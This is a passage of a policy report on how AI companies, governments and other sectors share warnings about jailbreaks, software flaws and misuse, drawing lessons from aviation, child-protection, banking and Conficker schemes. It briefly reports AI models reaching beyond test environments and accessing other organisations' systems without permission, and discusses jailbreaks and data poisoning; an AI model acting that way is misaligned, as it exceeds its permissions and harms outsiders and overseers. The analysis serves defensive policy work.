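Audits of AIS give almost no information about speed, although speed was the reason for building it. DHS OIG judged that CISA had shared indicators on time after checking 34 of the more than 11 million indicators from 2023 and 2024. One appendix describes these 34 as a random sample, and another as a selection based on the auditors' judgement. The review doesn't state how long any of them took to share.

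The auditors also cannot tell whether anyone used the indicators. CISA told them that its tools for receiving indicators are "not designed for, or meant to, capture the usefulness or usage" of what it distributes. The Center for Internet Security comes closer to measuring results. It runs a service that stops members' computers from connecting to malicious websites, and it has counted billions of blocked attempts. But one infected computer can make thousands of attempts in a day, and other security software might have stopped many of them anyway.

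To measure an exchange's benefit, recipients would have to record when each indicator arrived, when they loaded it, whether it matched any traffic, and whether another product already blocked that traffic. Suppose an exchange sends a hospital a million indicators, the hospital loads 100,000, and 200 of those match traffic over a year. If the hospital's commercial software already blocked 150 of the matches and 30 more were false alarms, the exchange contributed 20 useful blocks, while an audit that counted messages would report a million. Even the 20 would overstate the number of break-ins prevented, since an attacker who finds one address blocked can try another.

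## Case reports: sharing among AI companies and governments since 2025

In March 2025, six AI companies signed an agreement to warn one another about jailbreaks and other threats to their models. The US government planned its own exchange that summer and has since created two more bodies. In August 2026, a group of technology organisations proposed another. AI companies have also given some defenders early access to their strongest models, sharing capabilities rather than warnings.

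| Body or programme | Start | Who takes part | What it passes on | Results made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | March 2025 | Six AI companies | Jailbreaks, threats, dangerous model abilities | A statement that members have shared, without figures |
| AI-ISAC | Planned in July 2025 | Undecided | Threats to and from AI systems | None, because it has not opened |
| Early access programmes | February and April 2026 | Defenders chosen by OpenAI or Anthropic | Use of models that are good at hacking | Thousands of flaws found, far fewer known repairs |
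| Gold Eagle | July 2026 | US agencies, infrastructure companies, software developers | Reports of software flaws | A statement that reports are arriving, without figures |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange | Proposed in August 2026 | More than 120 organisations back it | AI incidents and near misses | None, because it is a draft |
| White House AI task force | October 2026 | Senior officials | Nothing yet | None |

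None of them has published how long a warning takes to arrive.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Leading AI companies set up the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in July 2023 to work together on safety. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, its executive director, Meserole (2026), named Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as its members in June. Sharing information about risks was part of the Forum's job from the start, but the companies took 20 months to sign an agreement. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, experts and lawyers spent about a year working out what the exchange would cover and how to protect the companies that used it. They only had to do that once, so sharing a warning might now take minutes.

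The agreement covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that undermine a model or its safeguards. Jailbreaks belong here, and so does data poisoning, where someone plants harmful material in the data a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to break into models or manipulate them. Members can share who may be responsible, how the attack works and any indicators.
- Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or acting without human control.

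Banks and hospitals have little need for the last category, dangerous abilities. A hospital can report a phishing email without revealing anything about its treatments, but an AI company that reports a dangerous ability tells competitors what its newest product can do. AI companies therefore probably hold back more about dangerous abilities than about jailbreaks.

The agreement is also narrow. It covers risks to national security and public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced hacking. It probably does not cover fraud, spam and sexual images, which make up most of the forum records in earlier sections. Members can still warn one another about these separately, as Anthropic did when it told other AI companies about the fake dating apps.

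Eleven months after the signing, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had "successfully shared" the kinds of information the agreement covers, including collections of jailbreaks. Members had also used the exchange to write guidance and build test questions for requests that could come from either a legitimate researcher or someone planning harm. Such materials help preserve knowledge, since a company can run a shared set of jailbreaks against every new model long after the engineers who found them have left.

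The update has no count of warnings, no delivery times and no example of a company that blocked an attack because another had warned it. It also has no breakdown of contributions by member, so one company could have supplied nearly everything, as one platform did for Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), the US government's exchange. Publishing the number of warnings and the median delay would not help attackers.

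The forum has one example of early warning from before the agreement. It arranged for researchers at other companies to hear about several jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and about OpenAI's misuse reports. That is close to the private notice that defenders need. But notice tied to a publication comes on the publication's schedule, and companies often publish misuse reports months after noticing the problem.

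The forum has six members, the same number as the group in the sharing game, where cooperation was easy to sustain as long as members could spot a free rider. A small group that meets regularly has a good chance of spotting one.

### Who is outside the forum

The forum's main weakness is that several AI developers don't belong to it. Elon Musk's xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, which also publishes AI models, aren't members. Neither are the Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. In the earlier example, there was a 65% chance that at least one of ten AI companies would fail to block a jailbreak. If six of the ten share warnings and each raises its probability of blocking the jailbreak from 90% to 99%, the chance that at least one company fails drops only to 38%.

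In February the forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other leading AI companies. That could bring in xAI fairly easily, but including the leading Chinese companies would be much harder because members accuse several of them of stealing from their models.

Some members began to cooperate against that copying, known as distillation, in April 2026. Meserole argued that distillation is a safety problem because the copy gains the original's abilities without its safeguards, and anyone can misuse the copy if its developer releases it for download. Companies also have a commercial reason to share warnings about distillation, since these help protect the members' common market, while warnings about jailbreaks mostly help others. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu gave up on Claude Fable and turned to another American company's model. If so, a warning from Anthropic would have helped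 that company know what to look for.

### The AI-ISAC

In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). The plan assigned the job of setting it up to the Department of Homeland Security, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Cybersecurity Dive reported in February 2026 that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector. It would probably help AI companies exchange threat information and brief the government, which could then alert businesses.

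Nick Andersen, a senior official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said that month that a draft memo was circulating among the agencies and that he knew of no timeline. Sixteen months after the plan, nothing made public since his remarks suggests that the centre has opened.

According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, Andersen said the government was taking care to avoid copying what private groups already did and to get the centre right so that the industry wouldn't later create a parallel one. But the Frontier Model Forum had signed its agreement four months before the plan came out, so the six largest sharers already had a parallel group. A government centre would be most useful to those the forum leaves out, such as smaller developers and the hospitals and utilities that use AI systems.

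Meserole told Congress that strengthening existing channels would be faster than building new institutions. He runs one of those channels, so he isn't neutral, but the history of AIS supports his view, because CISA built a working system that then lost two-thirds of its participants. He also asked for fewer and more useful warnings, which many recipients of AIS indicators also wanted.

### Gold Eagle

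The government moved much faster on software flaws. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which called for a clearinghouse to collect, check and prioritise flaws that AI tools were finding in large numbers. The clearinghouse opened six weeks later as Gold Eagle. The Treasury Department runs it with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

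The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had already begun receiving reports and promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before", but gave no figures. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) found that the launch added little detail to the executive order. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) pointed out that Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but can't order companies to make them.

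Cybersecurity Dive reported in August on how Gold Eagle works. Someone who finds a software flaw submits it through VINCE, an online system at Carnegie Mellon University. Software there removes duplicates and ranks the reports by urgency. Analysts at the university's CERT Coordination Center then decide which ones to take up with the software's maker, which writes a patch. Gold Eagle also aims to stop several teams from scanning the same software for the same flaws.

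The security experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive had several objections:

- Most people who find a flaw will still report it directly to the software's maker, so Gold Eagle will see only a small fraction. Researchers who haven't joined will go on scanning whatever they like.
- Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said the coordination centre lacks the money for enough analysts. Reports could wait for weeks or months.
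- A single store of unpatched flaws is a very attractive target for hackers.
- Coordinating repairs isn't the Treasury's job and it lacks the contacts, while researchers and software makers have trusted CERT for decades and have working relationships with CISA.
- Several industry projects already do similar work, including ones from IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the security firm Chainguard.

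Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, thought the government did not need to step in. Moussouris was more hopeful, because a clearinghouse that checks reports before they reach volunteers would spare them a lot of useless work. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, thought AI tools had already become much better at weeding out false reports. The many duplicates in Anthropic's ledger of findings support Moussouris's view.

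The timing data suggest that Gold Eagle would be most useful in helping organisations fix known flaws. Organisations took a median of 43 days to repair these flaws, so collecting reports faster won't help much if the patches then sit unused. The experts also most favoured having Gold Eagle tell operators which patches matter and what to do when they can't install one. The government knows things that private companies don't, such as which industries foreign spies are currently trying to break into.

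Gold Eagle depends on companies contributing. According to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), developers of open-source AI models are taking part, but the White House didn't name them. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, a former government security chief said that winning over industry could be one of the biggest challenges, partly because the government had said little about protections. Gold Eagle deals with software flaws, so it doesn't directly address jailbreaks.

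### A task force without CISA

CISA was the obvious agency to lead this work, but it had become much weaker by the time the strongest hacking models appeared. Cybersecurity Dive reported that more than a thousand staff had left, including experts in AI security. In Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), an industry source said companies found it harder to know whom to share threat intelligence with. Sharing depends on personal relationships, because a company can't easily send a sensitive warning to an official it has never met.

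On 4 October 2026, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The task force reports to the president and his chief of staff. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) describes its job as coordinating the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups.

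Nobody from CISA was on the list of members of the White House's AI task force. Experts warned a month later that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks (EconoTimes, 2026, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, citing Reuters). If a new scheme is designed without regard to CISA's forthcoming rules on incident reports, companies would have two places to report the same attack.

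Days before the announcement, the heads or senior executives of six companies had signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) reported that they promised internal controls, outside audits and regular meetings to set standards. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to both the accord and the Frontier Model Forum. xAI and Nvidia signed only the accord, so its meetings are one place where companies outside the forum could agree to exchange warnings. So far the planned meetings are about standards, which change much more slowly than jailbreaks.

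### Learning from near misses

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would cover incidents in which AI models reach beyond their test environments, which most existing exchanges handle badly. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed such incidents in 2026. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude got into other organisations' systems without permission. Such behaviour often has no patch, and the same model may not repeat it in the next test.

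*NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations, announced SAFE on 4 August. Companies would report incidents and near misses in confidence and promptly tell anyone affected. Reviewers would examine the whole system, including the model, its tools, the monitoring and the people in charge, then publish lessons for others to apply. Some lessons could be machine-readable tests or detection rules. No single company would control the findings.

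Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expected near misses to be the most valuable part of the sharing, because an AI agent's failed attempt to get past a barrier never makes the news, although other companies running similar agents would benefit from knowing about it. He is right, but companies also have the least incentive to share near misses. A company that has harmed an outsider will probably have to explain itself anyway, while a company whose agent failed can keep quiet without consequences.

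The proposal is still an open request for ideas. It promises "timely" notification but sets no deadline. Beyond respecting existing legal obligations, it doesn't specify what happens if a reported incident later leads to a lawsuit. The repeated escapes from test environments would have been a good first case for it. On their own, they can't show whether companies failed to learn from one another, because an incident can come to light long after it happened.

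### Early access for defenders

A warning is useful only if the recipient has the skill to act on it, so some AI companies have tried giving defenders their models before attackers have anything as good. OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, and Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April. Both programmes give selected security teams access to abilities that the companies restrict for ordinary customers. The teams find and repair vulnerabilities in their own systems, which gives them a lead until attackers can get a comparable model.

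Glasswing has the best public record in the table, because outsiders can examine some of what it produced. That record is mixed, because the timing data showed known repairs lagging far behind findings. Early access speeds up finding a method far more than it speeds up applying the repair.

This sharing also favours organisations that are already strong. Large banks were among the first companies to use Anthropic's Mythos model. Meserole expects AI to hit small operators in water, energy, health care and local government especially hard. A water company with one IT employee would struggle to fix 500 reported flaws.

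Some efforts try to correct this. The June executive order seeks access to advanced models for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. In September the Center for Internet Security, which runs the Multi-State ISAC, started a pilot with OpenAI, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). State and local governments, many of which have fewer than five security staff, will use OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses and decide what to fix first. The pilot seems a better test of the idea than Glasswing because it measures whether AI can make up for their lack of staff, but it is too new to have results.

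Access programmes depend on the company's judgement of who is a defender, and some researchers have reported losing access. An honest researcher could lose access by asking a model for a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, because an attacker would ask for the same thing. Independent researchers are most at risk because they have no large employer to vouch for them. Newcomers to the closed forums of misuse communities also need someone to vouch for them, but a criminal whom one forum turns away can often find another.

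### The gap in the law

The 2015 Act protects companies that share cyber threat information, but Congress wrote it with break-ins in mind. It covers "cyber threat indicators", which can include a method of defeating a security control, and that sounds a lot like a jailbreak. However, the Act protects a company only if it shares the information to protect a computer system, or the data on it, from a threat or a flaw. The Act also excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer product's terms of service. The results below follow from an ordinary reading of these definitions, though a court might read them differently.

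| Information shared | Does the 2015 Act protect it? |
|---|---|
| Address of a server that hackers used to steal files | Yes |
| Hidden text that made an AI agent leak a customer's files | Almost certainly |
| Jailbreak that gets a model to write malware | Probably, since sharing it helps to protect computers |
| Jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent | Unclear, since the danger is to people |
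| Pattern of requests behind a romance fraud | Probably not |
| Accounts that copied a model's answers | Unclear, and no if they only broke the terms of service |

The legal protection is therefore strongest for hacking, where defenders already had information exchanges, and weakest for some of the weapons risks that the Frontier Model Forum's agreement was meant to address. The forum's members rely on their own contract instead. A contract can keep shared information confidential, but it can't stop a customer or a government from suing.

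Outside the Act, ordinary competition law applies. It doesn't forbid competitors from exchanging safety information, and the legal risk is probably low when one company sends another the wording of a jailbreak. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission told companies that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. The risk grows if companies agree on which customers to refuse, which can look like a boycott. Cooperation against distillation comes closest to this, because the companies it targets are competitors.

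The forum said in February that its arrangements ensured compliance with antitrust law. In June, Meserole told Congress that companies need clear guidance, especially on distillation, about what antitrust and export control law allow them to share. He also wanted to know when the public could obtain information that companies give to the government voluntarily. The two positions are compatible, since lawyers may have approved everything members now share while advising them to leave out anything legally doubtful. Outsiders cannot count the warnings that companies never sent.

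Compulsory reporting could also discourage sharing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from a workshop in May, warns against designing exchanges that accidentally trigger a duty to report. If telling a competitor about a jailbreak started a legal deadline for telling a regulator, a cautious lawyer would advise against telling the competitor. The forum's members have an interest in lighter reporting duties, but the problem would be real whoever raised it.

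Business groups are citing AI threats in asking for a ten-year renewal of the 2015 Act (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). Renewing it unchanged would resolve none of the entries marked "unclear" in the table, but Congress could settle them by adding AI safeguards to the Act's definitions. Competition law may be quicker to clarify, because the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department could extend their 2014 statement to jailbreaks and misuse patterns without a new law, and the commission's chairman already sits on the White House task force.

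## Case reports from aviation, child protection, banking and emergency coalitions

The exchanges among AI companies are too new, and publish too little, for anyone to tell whether they work. Competitors in other fields have shared sensitive information for much longer. Airlines share reports of their crews' mistakes, internet platforms share digital fingerprints of abusive images, and banks share suspicions about customers. Outsiders have examined several of these schemes in detail.

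### Confidential reports from pilots

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountaintop on its way into Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

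The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme the following spring, but it failed. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from AOPA, the US association of private pilots, explains that the FAA realised its power to punish would discourage people from trusting it. So it asked NASA, which can't fine or suspend a pilot, to collect the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

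The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) waives the fine or suspension for a pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it to NASA within ten days, even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. The FAA may still record the violation. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, incompetence, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. The FAA can't use a report as evidence unless it concerns a crime or accident, which NASA refers to the authorities with the names attached.

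Two NASA analysts read each report within five working days, and one of them sometimes phones the reporter for details. NASA then date-stamps the part of the form with the reporter's name, returns it, and normally keeps no copy. The pilot can use this slip to prove the report was made in time. According to the FAA, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality since NASA took over.

The slip also solves much of the free-riding problem, because a pilot who reports a mistake gets something valuable in return, whether or not anyone else reports.

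The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month in its early days. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists 106,087 reports for 2023, up from 90,100 in 2014, and more than 2.3 million since the program began. The growth doesn't show that flying has become more dangerous, since people choose whether to report. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against drawing statistical conclusions from the number of reports alone.

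NASA has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports it has received. It can't order anyone to act on them, but people often do. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could misread in bad weather. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for a holding pattern, the loop that waiting aircraft fly. The reports also contributed to larger changes, including a 1981 rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation during critical parts of a flight. NASA chose which successes to describe, and it admits that nobody can know how many accidents the system prevented.

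### Pooled flight data

Because pilots can report only what they notice, the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme has since 2007 combined their reports with data from aircraft recorders, radar and other sources. Airlines remove the names of the crew and the company, then send the data to MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. A board with members from government, airlines, manufacturers and unions approves every study. According to the FAA (2020), participants may use the data only to address system-wide safety problems, and never to punish anyone. In return, each airline can compare its own record with an anonymous average.

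According to ASIAS, it began with seven airlines, while government auditors counted 11. By September 2020 it had 41, which accounted for 99% of air carrier operations, according to DOT Office of Inspector General (2021). Its flight records grew from under a million in 2007 to more than 31 million in 2020, alongside 500,000 safety reports.

In 2014, a joint team of government and industry adopted its first safety measures based entirely on ASIAS data, without a previous accident or incident. The same year, the FAA used the data to warn airlines about crews who tried to take off without extending the wing flaps. Other changes took much longer. A new approach path that keeps aircraft further apart when landing on parallel runways in Denver arrived in 2022, after a decade of work. ASIAS can't have caused the 83% fall in the rate of fatal airline accidents mentioned in the programme's history,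 because the joint team reported that fall in 2007, the year ASIAS began.

The promise not to punish anyone has drawbacks. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013) found that FAA inspectors, who oversee the airlines, couldn't use the confidential data. Of the inspectors and analysts who knew the system, 74% thought that seeing national trends would improve their work. The FAA had promised wider access to trends by 2010, but the 2021 audit found that inspectors still didn't have it. Airlines might well stop contributing if inspectors could read their records, but they would probably lose little if inspectors saw national trends, which name no airline.

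Immunity can also invite abuse. Many of the reports in ASIAS come from airlines' own non-punitive schemes, known as ASAP. AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program* describes an inspector general's finding that poor FAA guidance had allowed inconsistent use and potential abuse. He wrote that the FAA needed to make clear to employees that ASAP was not an amnesty.

### Warnings that nobody acted on

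On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency that investigates accidents, found that years of data had pointed to the danger. Its chairwoman, Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, gave Congress the details:

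- Between February 2020 and October 2024, pilots filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport through the airlines' schemes alone.
- About 15 times a month, collision-avoidance equipment told a crew near the airport to climb or descend.
- About 390 times a month, a helicopter and an aeroplane came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically.

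ASIAS had access to the data behind the last two figures but didn't actively monitor it. FAA software flagged 874 events in the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and the FAA's reviewers classified none of them as a near collision. The Army didn't take part in ASIAS, and its own safety system listed no near misses around the airport, according to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026). Most helicopter operators didn't know that their aircraft had set off alarms in airliners' cockpits. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures.

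The airport's controllers had understood the danger for years. After a near collision in the same area in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or removing the helicopter route, but the FAA did neither. The FAA also refused to mark the dangerous spots on the helicopter chart because, it said, "hotspots" was a term for movements on the ground. Within 44 days of the crash, it removed that stretch of the route from its charts.

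People in aviation had therefore found the problem and spread at least some of the warnings, but they failed to act on them. Some staff also feared retaliation for raising safety issues, despite the official promise of protection. The accident investigators want the FAA to define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of such encounters and promptly tell everyone involved in one. Prompt notification matters for any scheme that removes names, because an operator can't learn from an anonymous statistic that its own aircraft is the problem.

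### Fingerprints of known images

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, collects reports of online child sexual abuse. US law requires internet companies to report abuse material when they find it, and largely protects them from lawsuits for doing so. The centre received more than 20 million reports in 2024.

NCMEC also hosts lists of fingerprints, or hashes. Once a reviewer has confirmed that an image shows abuse, software converts it into a short code. Other companies compute the same kind of code for each image that users upload and check it against the list, so they can recognise the image without holding a copy, which would be illegal. PhotoDNA, a widely used system that Microsoft helped to develop in 2009, still recognises an image after someone has resized it or slightly changed its colours. Video is harder because companies use different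 fingerprinting systems. The Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025* lists a project to make these compatible.

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017, and its members share digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos. In March 2019, a gunman broadcast his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours, 1.2 million of them during upload. It also shared fingerprints of more than 800 visibly different versions with the other members. People had cropped the video, filmed it off a screen or edited it in other ways, so a single fingerprint would have missed many copies.

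Critics of GIFCT have focused on oversight. Outsiders can't inspect the database, so they can't tell how often members add news footage or evidence of war crimes to it. Countries largely agree on what child abuse images are, but not on what counts as terrorism. GIFCT originally relied on a United Nations sanctions list that mostly names Islamist groups, which left much far-right material outside its scope.

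A false entry in a shared list of known images can affect every company that uses the list, but matching images against it avoids the more common mistake of misjudging a new image. In 2021, Google closed the account of a San Francisco father over photographs of his toddler that he had taken for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google didn't restore the account. His photographs were new, so the system had to judge what they showed instead of matching them to known images.

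### Lantern

Abusers often meet a child on one platform and move the conversation to another. The Tech Coalition, an industry association, started Lantern in 2023 so that companies could warn one another about the people involved as well as the images. The coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* counts 31 members at the end of 2025, including three financial institutions, and 983,602 signals shared that year.

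| Type of signal | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Web addresses | 574,702 |
| Image and video fingerprints | 369,230 |
| Keywords and prompts for AI models | 32,729 |
| Account details | 6,941 |

A signal shared through Lantern must concern a breach of a company's rules against child sexual exploitation, and sharing it must be lawful, necessary and proportionate. The receiving company must investigate for itself and can act only if it finds a breach of its own rules, so a signal doesn't automatically close an account.

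In one case, Meta shared signals from a police investigation, and the payments company Block used them to find 18 accounts it linked to suspected sales of abuse images. Block would have struggled to interpret the payments without Meta's information. Signals from the streaming site Twitch led Meta to a children's football coach in Britain, and police arrested him.

Members reported acting against about 31,500 accounts in 2025 because of Lantern, in addition to any action by the company that sent the signal. The Tech Coalition's *Annual Report 2024* gives 100,000 for 2024. The Tech Coalition warns that such changes partly reflect how companies track results, which they report voluntarily. But it acknowledges that members are sharing fewer account details, which made up only 0.7% of the signals in 2025. It also wants more recent signals, because companies have often dealt with older cases by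 the time they hear about them.

Only 15 of the 31 members shared any signals in 2025, up from eight the year before. A member that sends nothing can still help by acting on what it receives, so it is not necessarily free riding, and 21 members reported results.

Lantern's measures of success are all counts of enforcement, so they don't show how many people lost an account by mistake. Members removed 44,210 signals during the year, but that total includes signals whose retention period had ended. The consultancy BSR has reviewed Lantern's effects on human rights, including the risk that innocent people lose access to banking. BSR's work is useful, but the Tech Coalition commissioned it, and a review of the rules can't replace an independent check of individual decisions.

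AI companies have played little part so far. Signals about AI-made abuse material rose from 327 in 2024 to 5,641 in 2025, but all came from social media companies, and most were links to services that digitally undress people. The Tech Coalition planned to involve AI service providers in 2026.

### Banks and their customers

A money launderer can spread payments over several banks so that no single bank sees anything odd. Section 314(b) of the 2001 USA PATRIOT Act lets financial institutions share information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. Each must register with the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, FinCEN, confirm that the other institution has registered, and keep the information confidential. The law then protects both from lawsuits over the sharing. A bank still may not reveal that it has filed a suspicious activity report with the government.

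FinCEN clarified in 2020 that banks don't need firm proof before they share information with each other. But the legal protection for sharing doesn't oblige a bank to answer another's question. Banks can contact each other directly, without a central hub, which keeps the scheme simple and private but leaves nobody with a full record of the questions, answers or delays. Outsiders therefore can't tell how well it works.

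In April 2024 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, opened COSMIC, a platform for sharing customer information, with six large banks. It covers the abuse of shell companies and trade finance, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. A bank may share a customer's details only if the customer's profile or behaviour matches defined warning signs. It can ask another bank for information, send information unprompted, or alert all the other banks about the customer, and the more intrusive steps require stronger grounds. The law protects banks that share in good faith and with reasonable care.

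Defined warning signs spare a bank's lawyers from deciding each case from scratch. They also protect customers a little, because a vague suspicion isn't enough. The regulator expects a bank to make its own assessment and hear the customer's explanation before ending the relationship. The platform's main weakness at launch was that it included only six banks, so a launderer they turned away could try another. Sharing was also voluntary, though the regulator planned to make some of it compulsory later.

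### The coalition against Conficker

In November 2008, a worm called Conficker began spreading between Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier. It eventually infected millions of machines. Each day the worm generated 250 new web addresses and checked them for instructions, so its creators needed to register only one to take control.

Researchers worked out how the Conficker worm chose the internet addresses it would contact. In February 2009, Microsoft, security firms, researchers and the organisations that manage internet addresses announced the Conficker Working Group, a joint effort to register or block those addresses before the worm's authors could use them. Within weeks, the authors released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day across more than a hundred national and other domains. The group persuaded registries around the world to cooperate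 and blocked most of the addresses.

A later review for the US Department of Homeland Security concluded that the group had kept the malware's authors from taking full control of the infected machines. The group was much less successful at cleaning the machines, and millions remained infected in 2010. The malware's authors had also added a way for infected machines to pass updates directly to one another. In April 2009 they used it to install spam software and a fake antivirus program on some machines.

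The group relied on personal trust and on volunteers who had other jobs, and it had little formal funding. It could start quickly because nobody had to negotiate a contract first. But the volunteers had to keep blocking addresses every day, long after the news coverage had faded and the authors had gone quiet. A permanent organisation could have paid people to do this tedious work.

### Comparing the schemes

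| Scheme | What people share | Who runs the hub | Who gets protection | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Mistakes and hazards | NASA | Reporters, from fines and suspensions | An advisory committee from across aviation |
| ASIAS | Flight data and safety reports | MITRE | Crews and airlines, through anonymity | A joint board and government auditors |
| NCMEC lists | Fingerprints of abuse images | NCMEC | Companies, from most lawsuits | Reviewers who confirm the images |
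| GIFCT | Fingerprints of terrorist material | A non-profit that industry founded | No special legal protection | Mainly its members |
| Lantern | Links, fingerprints, account details | Tech Coalition, on Meta's software | Members, by contract only | Tech Coalition, with outside reviews |
| Section 314(b) | Suspicions about customers | No central hub | Banks, from lawsuits | Bank regulators |
| COSMIC | Customer details that match warning signs | Singapore's regulator | Banks that act in good faith | The same regulator |
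| Conficker Working Group | Web addresses and infection data | Volunteers | No special legal protection | One later review |

NASA's independence from the FAA was essential to ASRS, yet COSMIC's hub belongs to the regulator. The difference is probably that pilots report their own mistakes, while banks report other people's suspected crimes. AI companies need to share both kinds of information. A report about a fraudster's account is like a bank's alert, so a government body could plausibly receive it. A report that a jailbreak defeated the company's safeguards is closer to a pilot's report, and a company would be more willing to send it to someone who can't fine it.

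Other features of aviation don't carry over so well to AI misuse. An airliner crash is public, and independent investigators can obtain the records and ask who knew what. That is how the warnings around Washington came to light. Someone who loses money to a fraudulent message may never learn that a chatbot wrote it, so nobody goes back to check which company had seen the method before. Pilots are also personally at risk from the hazards they report.

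The success of image fingerprints depends even more on the field they are used in. A cropped photograph is still recognisably the same photograph, but a user can reword a harmful request entirely or take it to another chatbot. A shared list of jailbreak texts would still catch people who paste them unchanged, as many forum readers probably do. Catching reworded versions takes software that classifies text by meaning, which brings back the risk of mistakes like Google's. Requests are also often harder to judge than images, because an honest researcher's request can look just like an attacker's, while nobody has an innocent reason to upload a known abuse image.

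Publishing lessons is also riskier when there is an opponent. NASA can send its lessons to every pilot in a monthly newsletter because a confusing chart doesn't become more dangerous when people read about it. Conficker's creators, however, changed their worm within weeks of the effort to block it. People who misuse AI models can react in the same way, so a public newsletter of working jailbreaks would be a bad idea.

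## Institutional designs for defenders of AI systems

Defenders of AI systems lose time at several points. A company that spots a new jailbreak gains little by warning its competitors, and it may fear a fine or a lawsuit if it admits that its safeguards failed. Some developers share nothing. When a company does share a warning, its lawyers have to approve it, and engineers at the other companies have to turn it into a working filter. Outsiders who find a flaw often don't know whom to tell. No exchange publishes how long its members take to protect their users, so nobody can see which delay matters most.

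Each problem has a plausible remedy, and most of the remedies have a precedent in another field.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange among companies, researchers and governments that helps everyone prepare for attacks that haven't reached them yet. Incident reporting means notifying a public authority after a particular event, usually because the law requires it. Incident response means containing the damage and repairing what failed.

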